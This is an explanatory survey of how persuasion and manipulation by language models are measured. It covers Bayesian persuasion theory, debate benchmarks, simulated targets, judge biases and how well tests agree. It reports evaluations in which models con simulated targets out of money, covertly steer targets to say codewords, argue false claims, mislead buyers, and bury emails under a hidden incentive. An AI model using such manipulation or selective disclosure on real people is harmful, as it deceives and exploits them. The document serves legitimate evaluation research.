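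The standard example has a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation, the judge convicts exactly the guilty 30%.

The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect test whose error rate the judge knows. Suppose the test flags every guilty defendant and also flags an innocent one with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

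0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

The judge convicts only if this is at least 0.5, so 0.7*q* can be at most 0.3 and *q* at most 3/7. At *q* = 3/7, the test flags 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all defendants. Out of 100, it flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent.

No other rule gets more convictions. A rational judge's beliefs, averaged over the test's possible results, must equal the starting belief of 0.3, which economists call Bayes plausibility. Here the judge's belief is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, so if a share *p* of cases ends in conviction, 0.5*p* can't exceed 0.3, and *p* can't exceed 0.6.

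The judge does not benefit from the test, because relying on it leads to the wrong verdict in 30 cases out of 100, the same as acquitting everyone would. The prosecutor has told no lies, yet has obtained twice as many convictions as full disclosure would have produced.

All of this depends on the prosecutor committing to a reporting rule in advance. If the prosecutor could decide what to report after seeing each result, they would flag every innocent defendant too. The judge would expect this, so a flag would mean nothing and nobody would go to prison. An advocate whom the target doesn't trust to follow a rule is in much the same position.

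### Turning debates into persuasion games

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses this theory to design a test and a training environment for models. The claims come from four collections of human debates and arguments, including ChangeMyView. One model, the sender, argues for a claim, and another, the receiver, rates its support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support) and may reply with questions. The gain is the rise in the receiver's score after either one message or three rounds. The test uses 475 claims.

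The table shows average gains, in points, with a small Llama model (Llama-3.1-8B) as the receiver.

| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained to persuade | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | −0.01 | 0.21 |

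A single message barely persuaded the receiver, whichever model sent it. Over three rounds, the strongest models at the time were much more persuasive than the others. Their successive messages also varied more in meaning, which Cheng and You take as a sign that these models adapt what they disclose. It could also mean that the models have more arguments to offer.

Cheng and You trained the smallest model with reinforcement learning, having it argue about 2,700 claims and rewarding it for raising the receiver's support. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of a Llama model more than twenty times its size but less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's. The model also improved against receivers it had not practised on. Its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.86 against a Qwen model.

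Those figures also depend heavily on the receiver. The untrained small model moved Mistral by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama, so a gain in this test means little unless the receiver is named. Cheng and You also asked 45 people to read 149 of the transcripts, all with DeepSeek-R1 as the sender and Llama as the receiver. Depending on the round, the readers judged the direction of the receiver's response reasonable in 77–85% of cases. They therefore found the simulation plausible, but nobody measured whether the same arguments would have moved them.

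The test measures something closer to ordinary advocacy than to persuasion as the theory defines it. The instructions describe a rational sender who designs signals about the state of the world, but then assign the sender a claim to defend. The sender never commits to a rule that the receiver can see, and the claims are controversial, with no known truth. The researchers therefore can't calculate the best possible result, as one can for the prosecutor, and say how close a model came to it.

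The receiver also does not behave quite like the judge. Under Bayes plausibility, a rational receiver's average belief stays where it started. If the score measured only how strongly the receiver believed the claim, rounding to whole points could raise a rational receiver's average score over many claims by at most one point. DeepSeek-R1 raised the average by 1.27 points. Either the receiver fails to allow for the sender arguing one side, or its score measures something other than belief. Cheng and You accept that models are not perfectly rational receivers.

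### Does persuading people require understanding them?

Someone who hears that language models out-persuade professional fundraisers may conclude that the models are very good at reading people.

1. Language models are good at persuading people.
2. A persuader can be good at persuading people only by working out what they know and want.
3. Therefore language models are good at working out what people know and want.

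The experiments on debaters and canvassers support the claim that models persuade well, but the claim that doing so takes insight into the target is more doubtful. In the role-play games, o3 persuaded half of its targets while asking almost no questions and using facts that would rarely have moved someone who cared only about the assigned values. Human persuaders did much the same, although they had shown against the bot that they could plan when they had to. Working out what another person knows is hard, and it's often unnecessary because a generally good argument is enough.

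One could defend the argument by limiting it to persuasion that requires such insight. The hidden games against the bot come close to requiring it, but o3 failed at them, so no successful example supports the narrower argument.

The experiments show that persuasive success is poor evidence of understanding, but o3's failure does not show that models have no grasp of minds. Beating the bot also takes patience, memory and thinking to ask questions, and o1-preview did well once the format suggested asking them. A persuader that asks few questions may still have insight, because it can infer a good deal from what people say unprompted.

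Understanding the target may still help to persuade some people. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may outperform models like o3 when the target weighs each argument carefully, because general-purpose points are less likely to persuade such a target. They haven't tested this, since the careful target in their experiments was a program.

### When the persuader already has a profile

A persuader that starts with a profile of its target can skip asking what the target knows and values, the step at which o3 was weakest. When o3 could see this information, its success against the bot rose from 6% to 65%. Failure when the information is hidden is therefore no reassurance about a model that has been briefed on its target or remembers months of conversations with the same user.

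Two differences may explain why this information helps so much when personal data adds less than half a point to a model's effect on political opinions. First, the revealed condition lists which relevant facts the target is missing and how the target values every consequence of the choice, while a list of someone's age, party and job contains neither. Second, the bot responds only to the right facts, so success depends on knowing which ones they are. People respond to many things, and with role-players the revealed values raised o3's success only from 51% to 66%, which could be chance.

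The danger from detailed knowledge is therefore probably greatest with targets that resemble the bot, such as an official who must apply published criteria or a software agent that buys whatever scores best on its owner's list of requirements. A persuader who knows the criteria and the gaps in the target's information can choose true facts that change the decision and leave out the option that would have suited the target better. Checking each statement for accuracy would not catch this, so the target would have to ask about proposals that nobody has mentioned.

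## Tests with simulated targets and machine judges

The rational bot in MindGames followed fixed rules, but in most automated persuasion tests the target is a language model that argues back, and often another model scores the results. To build such a test, researchers choose a task, instructions for the persuader, a simulated target, a number of turns, a scorer and a metric. Each choice can change which model looks most persuasive.

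### One conversation from start to finish

In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change one another's opinions. In one conversation, the persuader is instructed to seek complete support for the claim that social media companies should not be liable for their users' harmful posts. The target is told only that it is a sensible AI agent that should discuss the claim and decide, so it doesn't play any particular person.

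The target speaks first and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). It gives a 2, arguing that companies without liability might become careless. The persuader answers that liability could lead to censorship. The target accepts that risk but stays at 2 and suggests penalties for companies that repeatedly fail to act. The persuader objects that "harmful content" is too vague a term to enforce evenly, and the target moves to 3. When asked for its final opinion, it gives a 4.

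The metric divides the change in score by the largest change possible in that direction. For a rise this is (final − initial) / (5 − initial), so going from 2 to 4 scores 2/3. For a fall it is (final − initial) / (initial − 1), so going from 2 to 1 scores −1. With a target that starts at 2, a one-point fall therefore cancels three one-point rises. The researchers started every persuader with the same opening message and score from a given target, which keeps the comparison between persuaders fair. Comparisons of how easily different targets are persuaded are less reliable, because the targets start from different opinions.

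The persuader sent one message in the short version of the test and up to four in the long one. The first two messages produced most of the effect. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were the most persuasive, but the ranking is out of date because all the models tested are from 2024 or earlier.

The target rates its own opinion. To check these ratings, annotators read 125 conversations and judged whether the target was for, against or neutral at each turn. They matched the target's rating 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63. The ratings therefore fit the target's words fairly well, though this doesn't show that a person would have changed their mind. Some targets also gave inconsistent ratings. When the researchers repeatedly asked a small Llama model for its opinion, its average answer differed from its opening score by 1.13 points,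 so a one-point shift in that model may not be due to persuasion.

The long version also produced false successes. When a weak persuader had to defend a false claim, a strong target sometimes persuaded it to change sides. The target then reported agreeing with the persuader, which was now defending the truth. The target's agreement score fell again when the final question reminded it of the original claim. Without that question, the test would have counted these cases as successful persuasion.

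### What counts as success

Some tests have no conversation. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024), models rewrote short texts, such as news excerpts and debate contributions, to sound more or less persuasive. The resulting dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, has 2,697 pairs. Three people with humanities degrees read each pair, chose the text with more persuasive language, and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. The researchers turned each answer into a score from −3 to 3 and trained a model to predict the average score for new pairs.

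The raters' agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This somewhat overstates their agreement, because the researchers replaced sets of ratings that failed attention checks or differed too much from the others. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement, since ratings of 3, −3 and 1 have the same average (0.33) as ratings of 1, 1 and −1. The main limitation is that the test measures style, so a text succeeds if it sounds more persuasive, whether or not anyone believes it.

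In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) built a test, PersuasionBench, from the behaviour of real audiences. Companies often post the same message twice in different words, and one version gets more likes. They collected 1.57 million pairs of similar posts, each pair from the same account and no more than 45 days apart. In the test, a model has to predict which version got more likes, or rewrite the weaker one. Most models were barely better than chance at predicting but did much better at rewriting.

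The two tasks are scored differently, which helps explain that contrast. Predictions are checked against the actual number of likes. Rewritten posts are scored by model judges, human judges and measures of similarity to the more popular version, so a good score for rewriting is a forecast of popularity. The paper also gives conflicting figures for GPT-4o against the best human marketer. According to the abstract, the model loses 36% of the time, but the introduction gives the human a 64% chance of winning. Likes are also a loose measure of persuasion, since people can enjoy a post without buying the product.

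OpenAI's games score the persuader on what the target does. In MakeMePay, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, one model plays a con artist and another a "mark" who has just received an imaginary $100. The best model depends on whether the metric counts payments or dollars. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, more than any other model tested, but deep research, another OpenAI system, took the largest share of the money, 21%. One strategy that worked for GPT-4.5 was to ask for only $2 or $3.

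According to Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models?*, when OpenAI's o1 played a con artist in 2024 tests, it got money about 25% of the time before the company added safety measures and about 11% afterwards. The drop may reflect less willingness to play the role more than less ability.

The target's instructions matter just as much. The reusable version of *Make Me Pay* in Inspect Evals offers three targets. The default one is cautious and rational. The guarded one is warned that the other player will try to deceive it and told not to give money away for any reason. The generous one has the goal of giving the money away as soon as possible. Readers can learn little from a success rate in this game unless they also know which target the persuader faced.

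In MakeMeSay, the persuader tries to get the target to say a codeword, such as "crate". It wins only if the target says the word first and can't identify it afterwards. The full test has 50 codewords and 32 conversations for each. In 2024, GPT-4o won 30% of the time and o1 40%, according to Inspect Evals, and GPT-4.5 reached 72% in early 2025. The game tests hidden steering and doesn't require the persuader to change the target's opinions. OpenAI doubted how much its tests revealed about real influence, which often depends on personalisation, wide distribution, repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

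A model judge can also grade the persuader's conduct. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), a judge reads the whole conversation and rates the persuader's effectiveness from 1 to 5. A persuader gets a 3 for offering reasoned arguments, responding to concerns and showing flexibility, so it could earn that score without changing the target's mind at all.

### Targets with reasons of their own

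Many simulated targets have a belief and a wish but no history that explains them. *A Thousand Faces*, a test from October 2026, adds that history. For example, two people might both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend, but one remembers a leaking tent and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent may persuade the first person, but the second needs to hear that someone else will organise the trip.

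The researchers started from fact-checks, news reports and official announcements on 200 topics. For each topic, a model wrote descriptions of five people who hold a mistaken view for different reasons. Each description covers the person's circumstances and relevant experiences, what they have read, whom they trust, the beliefs that support their view and the counterarguments they have already heard. A separate model reviewed the descriptions. During the test, the model playing the target receives the full description, while the persuader receives only the general situation, its goal and the conversation.

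One of the 1,000 targets, Troy, owns a small telescope and knows that objects stay warm after a heat source fades. He therefore thinks recent global warming is a delayed effect of the sun. The persuader opens by saying that solar trends don't match the warming. When the model playing Troy isn't given his background, it gives in at once and promises to correct his claim the next time the subject comes up. When it is given the background, Troy replies that a delay would explain the mismatch. The persuader then points out that the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which delayed heat from the sun can't explain, and Troy changes his mind.

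Troy's biography gives him an objection that the usual argument doesn't address. But the instructions also make targets resist, because they tell the model to assess sources critically, weigh challenges against the person's existing reasons, use its own judgement under pressure and give a repeated argument no extra weight unless it adds new evidence. The success rates don't show how much of the resistance comes from the biographies and how much from these instructions.

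DeepSeek wrote all the persuasive messages, up to seven per conversation. The most successful method, adapted from Cheng and You, estimates the target's support after each reply and uses the estimate to write the next message. The table shows how often this method succeeded. In each row, one model plays the target and, in a separate call, judges whether the persuader succeeded.

| Target and judge | CToMPersu | DailyPersuasion | INSPIRED | A Thousand Faces |
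|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 92% | 89% | 100% | 37% |
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 89% | 82% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6 | 81% | 86% | 88% | 10% |

A test can be too easy to separate good persuaders from mediocre ones. On INSPIRED, where the persuader recommends a film, DeepSeek persuaded a DeepSeek target in 99% of conversations without planning, so planning could add almost nothing. But not every older test has this problem. On CToMPersu, with GPT-5 nano as the target, planning raised success from 65% to 89%, a gain about as large as on *A Thousand Faces*, where success rose from 25% to 49%.

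Part of the gap comes from how success is defined. CToMPersu and DailyPersuasion, the dataset behind PersuGPT, count clear agreement or willingness to act, and INSPIRED counts a commitment to watch a trailer. *A Thousand Faces* requires the target to accept the corrected account and to intend to correct its earlier claim, with no conditions left. For instance, one target, Arlene, agreed to tell people that the broadcaster CNBC denied publishing a disputed headline, but still suspected that it had appeared earlier. The judge recorded a rejection, even though she ended with "We're good, then". Under a looser rule, this might have counted as a success. Researchers would need to apply the same rule to similar tasks to find out how much more compliant the older targets are.

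A target that is harder to persuade is not necessarily more realistic, since anyone can make a target harder by ordering it to refuse, as the guarded mark shows. The researchers have evidence that their targets follow their descriptions. The supplied background supported 85% of the targets' statements about themselves, compared with 62% for CToMPersu. Three graduate students also found the targets' personal reasons easier to identify. These checks measure how well a model follows a script. The researchers didn't test the same arguments on real people who hold Troy's view, so nobody knows whether 37% is closer to the human rate than 90%.

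The script also leaves much of the target's behavior undetermined. In a further check, three models each answered the same 3,000 messages in character, with DeepSeek judging every reply. DeepSeek and GPT-5 nano agreed in 89.42% of cases on whether the target had fully accepted the argument, but both refused so often that chance alone would produce 88.76% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.8942 − 0.8876) / (1 − 0.8876), or about 0.06. Knowing that one model's Troy gave in is almost no help in predicting whether another model's Troy would. Even repeated answers from the same model agreed only modestly, with kappas from 0.15 to 0.40.

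### Do simulated targets react like people?

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones. It uses 2,790 real conversations in which a language model tried to sell a Chinese matchmaking service to parents of adult children. Of these, 793 ended in a payment. In a test on 374 conversations, a model was given the parent's profile and the real exchange up to a certain point, and wrote the parent's next reply. Another model labelled the real and simulated replies by how close the parent seemed to buying.

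The simulated parents resembled the real parents who went on to pay, but showed more interest than those who never paid. When the real parent never paid, 25% of the real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 22% of the real replies showed the parent considering a purchase, compared with 40% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price. The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real parents and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. A developer who trained a persuader on these simulated customers would teach it to pitch too often.

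Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient. Its replies as non-buyers became about right, but its replies as eventual buyers became too reluctant. The average looked realistic, although the difference in error between the two groups hardly changed. Making all simulated targets more stubborn to correct for compliance will therefore lower success rates, but the test may still be wrong about who gives in and to which argument. Chen's evidence comes from one service, though, and no person checked the labels.

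Newer simulators can instead push back more often than real users do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real and simulated replies in ordinary conversations with AI assistants. Real users pushed back 20.5% of the time when the assistant challenged their position and 8.2% when it endorsed it. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After challenges, Luna pushed back 21% of the time when another model judged the assistant correct and 49% when that model judged the assistant wrong. For real users, the figures were 19% and 24%.

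In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. The assistant agreed, and the real user repeated the argument. Luna, which was supposed to hold the user's view, explained why that view was mistaken. A target like this would be a poor test of persuasion about facts, because it would resist falsehoods that its character believes. Two Claude models and another GPT model responded to agreement and disagreement more like people do, but they pushed back far more often overall, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 objected to half of all challenges.

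In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, instead of only before and after the conversation. About half of those whose opinions they traced barely changed them. The others shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back.

The researchers also tested simulated targets with a persuader that only repeats that the claim is true, or that it is false. This repetition moved an ordinary model target more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case about internet censorship, repetition raised the target's belief from 3 to 92 on a 0–100 scale, while GPT-5 left it at 3. The repeating persuader came second out of six. This casts doubt on results such as those of Ju and colleagues, who found that repeating a false claim helped a Qwen model to convince other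 models.

Moore and colleagues built a different kind of target, one with a small network of related beliefs. For example, its view on whether social media make people stupid depends partly on its view on whether short videos harm attention. A model splits each persuasive message into separate claims, and each claim strengthens or weakens the relevant beliefs. A model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. The persuader that repeated itself ranked last against this target.

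A model judge gave the conversations with the new target 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for ordinary model targets. The evidence that the new target matches people's actual opinions is much weaker. The researchers paired simulated targets with people who had similar starting beliefs and measured how far apart their final beliefs were. The average error was 0.143 for the new target and 0.145 for the ordinary one, a negligible difference. Nobody has shown that the new target predicts people's opinions more accurately, although it does resist empty repetition better.

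Other checks have given more favourable results but were less demanding. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of conversations about health misinformation, three annotators gave simulated users an average of 3.87 out of 5 for how well they fitted their assigned health literacy and commitment to their beliefs. As in *A Thousand Faces*, this shows that the models followed their descriptions. Comparisons with actual people, such as the small one for Ψ-Bench, have found only moderate agreement.

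### Biases of model judges

A model judge may favour the longer of two texts, or the one shown first. Researchers can detect the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks message A in 70 of 100 comparisons when A comes first and in 50 of 100 when A comes second. The 20-point difference comes from the order, and the average of 60% is a fairer estimate. Pauli and colleagues trained their scorer on both orders of each pair, so that swapping the texts should only reverse the sign of the score.

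Length is harder to control for. Pauli and colleagues told the models to keep each rewritten text about as long as the original, but the more persuasive versions still tended to be longer and the less persuasive ones shorter, so a scorer could learn to reward length. Making all messages the same length would create a different error, because people do seem to be persuaded by messages that contain more information. A useful check would be to pad messages without adding new claims. If the padded messages get higher scores from the judge but don't change people's opinions more than the originals do, the judge is rewarding length.

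Judges can also miss disagreements. On a public set of conversations, Huang's judge detected only about 45% of them. It agreed fairly well with a judge from another company, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.75, but two judges can agree because both overlooked the same polite refusal. A test with such a judge would make targets look more compliant than they are.

Bozdag and colleagues found judges unreliable enough that they preferred to ask the target for its opinion. They also support their method by noting that it ranked three Claude models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic test, in which people rated a claim before and after reading an argument. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six.

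### What researchers can't try on people

Simulation lets researchers study attempts at persuasion that could hurt a real target. Bozdag and colleagues had models argue for false answers to 817 questions, some of them about health. Experimenters can mislead volunteers about a harmless quiz question and correct them afterwards, but they can't responsibly talk hundreds of patients out of a treatment to see which argument works. They also can't con people out of their savings, or let a persuader practise on thousands of lonely users until it finds their weaknesses. Simulated targets also let researchers test whether models will try to persuade people of seriously harmful things.

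These are also the topics on which researchers have the least human data for checking a simulation. They can compare a simulated target with volunteers on milder topics, but assuming that it stays accurate on dangerous ones is risky. Chen found that even within one matchmaking service, the simulation was accurate for parents who eventually paid but wrong for those who didn't.

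## Whether the tests measure one ability

Anyone who calls one model more persuasive than another, without naming a task, assumes that the first would outperform the second on most persuasion tasks. That would be reasonable if persuasiveness were a single ability that a model applied equally to a political debate, a charity appeal and a scam. Each test would then measure this ability with some error, and a model that did well on one would usually do well on the others. If the tests measure different abilities, a high score on one is a poor predictor of scores on the others.

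Researchers can check whether the tests measure one ability by giving several of them to the same models. They compare the models' rankings rather than their scores, because one test may be scored in dollars and another in points on an opinion scale.

### Rank correlation and reliability

Suppose five models take a test of political argument and also play a game in which they try to get money out of a target.

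| Model | Rank in argument | Rank in the money game | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If no models tie, the formula is

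ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 14)/(5 × 24) = 0.3. This is weak agreement. The five models form ten pairs, and the two tests put six of those pairs in the same order, when coin tosses would match five on average.

Tests can disagree because they measure different things or because they are noisy. To estimate the noise, researchers split a test's items at random into two halves and rank the models on each half. The correlation between the two rankings, corrected for the shorter length of each half, gives the test's reliability, which is 1 for a test without noise. Even if two tests measure exactly the same ability, noise limits their expected correlation to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4,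 the limit is √0.36 = 0.6.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Scoring messages by word count would produce nearly the same ranking of models every time, but it would rank them by wordiness. Model judges can have a similar fault. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges and found that many gave consistent verdicts when asked again but strongly favoured an answer because of its position.

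### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues published the first comparison of existing automated persuasion tests on a common set of models. All tests that needed a target used GPT-4.1 mini, and all that needed a judge used GPT-4o. Using the same target and judge should make the tests agree more than they would in their original forms.

The table shows each test's reliability and how closely its ranking followed general capability. The researchers measured general capability with two benchmarks, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions.

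| What the model has to do | Type of task | Reliability | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an opinion on a social or political issue | Rational | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Make a text sound more persuasive | Rational | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant target into a harmless request | Rational | 0.90 | 0.50 |
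| Get the target to say a codeword unnoticed | Manipulative | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Con the target out of money | Manipulative | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| Convince the target of a false claim | Manipulative | 0.98 | −0.57 |
| Win a group over to a wrong answer | Manipulative | 0.74 | Not analysed |

The group debate was the only test whose reliability fell below the researchers' standard of 0.80. They had capped each message at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Removing the cap raised reliability to 0.93 but also changed which models looked persuasive. The new ranking had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old one.

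Across the other eight tests, the average correlation was 0.25. At that level, two tests put a given pair of models in the same order a little under 60% of the time. Correcting for noise raises the average only to 0.29, and researchers usually want at least 0.7 before they treat two tests as measures of the same thing. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

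The average is uncertain because it depends on which models the researchers chose. Its plausible range is 0.00 to 0.50, so the tests may agree moderately or not at all, but they don't agree strongly.

Most of the agreement between the tests comes from the weaker models, since the smallest ones score near the bottom on nearly all of them. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Some drop is expected because models of similar ability are harder to rank, and five models give only a very rough estimate. But someone choosing between two leading models can't rely on any one of these tests to show which is generally more persuasive.

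Even a single test may combine different abilities. The test about eating meat has one target who is easy to persuade and one who is hard, and the models' rankings with the two correlated at −0.30. The combined score was fairly reliable, but it did not show that different models did well with each target.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three reliable tests of manipulation had an average correlation of 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational persuasion tests. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two models on four of the five rational persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

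The results seem to show one ability to argue and several unrelated abilities to manipulate, but eight tests are too few to establish this. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and some would look meaningful by chance. The split between rational persuasion and manipulation would arise by chance about 4% of the time if considered alone, but 39% of the time after allowing for all eighteen groupings, so they call the pattern only indicative. The label "rational" is also loose, because the persuader can use fifteen manipulative strategies in the test with harmless requests. The researchers classed that test as rational because its goal doesn't require manipulation.

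How a test was scored, such as by a judge or by the target's own rating, did not clearly affect which tests agreed, but with only eight persuasion tests, an effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The scoring method does seem to matter for AI tests more broadly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 tests of capability and safety on 53 models. They found that shared use of model judges predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. They also found that safety tests meant to measure the same quality often agree weakly, so weak agreement is not unique to persuasion tests.

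### How refusals change the ranking

In the main analysis, Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. When they excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of this rise came from excluding Claude Fable 5.1's codeword games, all of which it refused. Most of the rest came from the con game, which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B nearly always refused.

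These figures leave out indirect refusals. In the false-claim test, where the model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright but corrected the claim in 64% of its texts. When it argued as asked, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

A success rate on this test is roughly the share of texts that argue for the claim multiplied by the success rate of those texts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives 0.36 × 0.91, or about 33%. A much weaker persuader that always argued for the claim and convinced the target a third of the time would get the same score. The two models would pose different risks, because anyone who found a way to make GPT-5.6 Sol comply would have the stronger persuader.

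The fifteen models declined to argue for the false claim in 12% to 84% of their texts, either openly or by correcting it. Models that declined more often ranked lower (ρ = −0.81), so the test mostly measured whether models followed the instruction. When the researchers counted only texts that argued for the false claim, the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

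The 91% figure may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to persuade. If the model corrected obvious falsehoods and argued only for obscure ones, it was scored on easier claims than a model that argued for everything. A fairer comparison would use only the claims that every model argued for. GPT-4.1 mini also both played the target and labelled the texts, so the weakness that kept some half-hearted arguments from convincing it may also have led it to label them as corrections.

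### General capability

Tests can also agree because capable models do better at almost everything. The rankings from the test on social and political opinions correlated more strongly with the capability score (0.90) than with any other persuasion test (at most 0.73). The test may partly measure whether a model can follow the conversation and stay on topic. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite an earlier study on people in which most of the advantage of larger models disappeared after researchers adjusted for these basic skills.

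Controlling the rankings for capability lowered the average correlation among the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between the opinion test and the meat test fell from 0.56 to about zero. But the correlation between the meat test and the false-claim test rose from −0.11 to 0.39, because more capable models had ranked higher on the meat test but lower on the false-claim test, where they declined the task more often.

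It is debatable whether capability should be removed from persuasion scores at all. Knowing relevant facts and answering objections correctly are part of persuading someone, so a model that does them better is more persuasive. Removing capability is useful for the narrower purpose of finding out whether a persuasion test measures anything that an ordinary capability test doesn't.

### Manipulation across different settings

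Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found even less agreement across five settings they built. In each setting, they ranked six models by how much each manipulated others when its instructions allowed it. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs of settings had negative correlations. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative as a salesperson.

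Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. Their results don't fully support this, because correlations across six models are very imprecise. The strongest correlation in the study was −0.60, and two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

The settings also score very different behaviour. The debate score depends on whether model jurors change their beliefs, so a model needs skill to do well. The sales score counts misleading answers about a product, whether or not the buyer believes them. When a committee chooses between candidates, the score is the bias in the model's private rating before any discussion, so it doesn't measure influence on others. A model with a stable tendency to lie could still rank differently on these measures.

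The study gives better evidence about what makes models manipulate more. The researchers varied the instructions (from requiring honesty to permitting manipulation), the reward, and how much the model needed manipulation to succeed. This need mattered most when models made claims about facts, as in sales, where a model selling a faulty product misled the buyer more. When models chose how to act or what to commit to, the instructions or the reward mattered most. In a bargaining game, a heavy penalty for overstating one's valuation nearly eliminated lying in five of the six models but hardly affected Llama 3.3 70B.

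The researchers then predicted the result for a sixth setting, in which a model sorts a user's email and has a hidden incentive to bury messages on one topic. As they expected, the instructions mattered much more than the number of messages on that topic. The ranking of two models can therefore reverse when the instructions change, even if the task stays the same.

### Sounding persuasive and winning a debate

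The winner of a test can also depend on whether the result is based on onlookers' judgments or formal rules. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, created PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and models debate in writing. It hosted 192 debates about British government policy on health care, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and three versions each of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium: the model alone, a team of agents that draft and select sentences, and a team that can also look up political arguments.

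The ranking of perceived persuasiveness is based on 9,702 judgements by online raters, who compared short excerpts from different debates. All nine versions of the models ranked above every student. Individual raters often disagreed, but averaging their judgements gave a stable result. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters produced similar rankings.

The formal ranking uses rules that the argumentation researcher Henry Prakken described in 2006. Software labels each sentence as a claim, a request for a reason, a reason, a question, a concession or a retraction. A debater loses by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Conceding a smaller point doesn't end the debate. If nobody has lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

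Under these rules, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. GPT-4o's team with access to political arguments fell from first place to thirteenth. The models still placed higher than the students on average, at 8th compared with 14th, but the gap was smaller than in the raters' ranking, where the averages were 5th and 16th. The published places give a correlation of about 0.40 between the two rankings, which is higher than the average correlation between pairs of automated tests.

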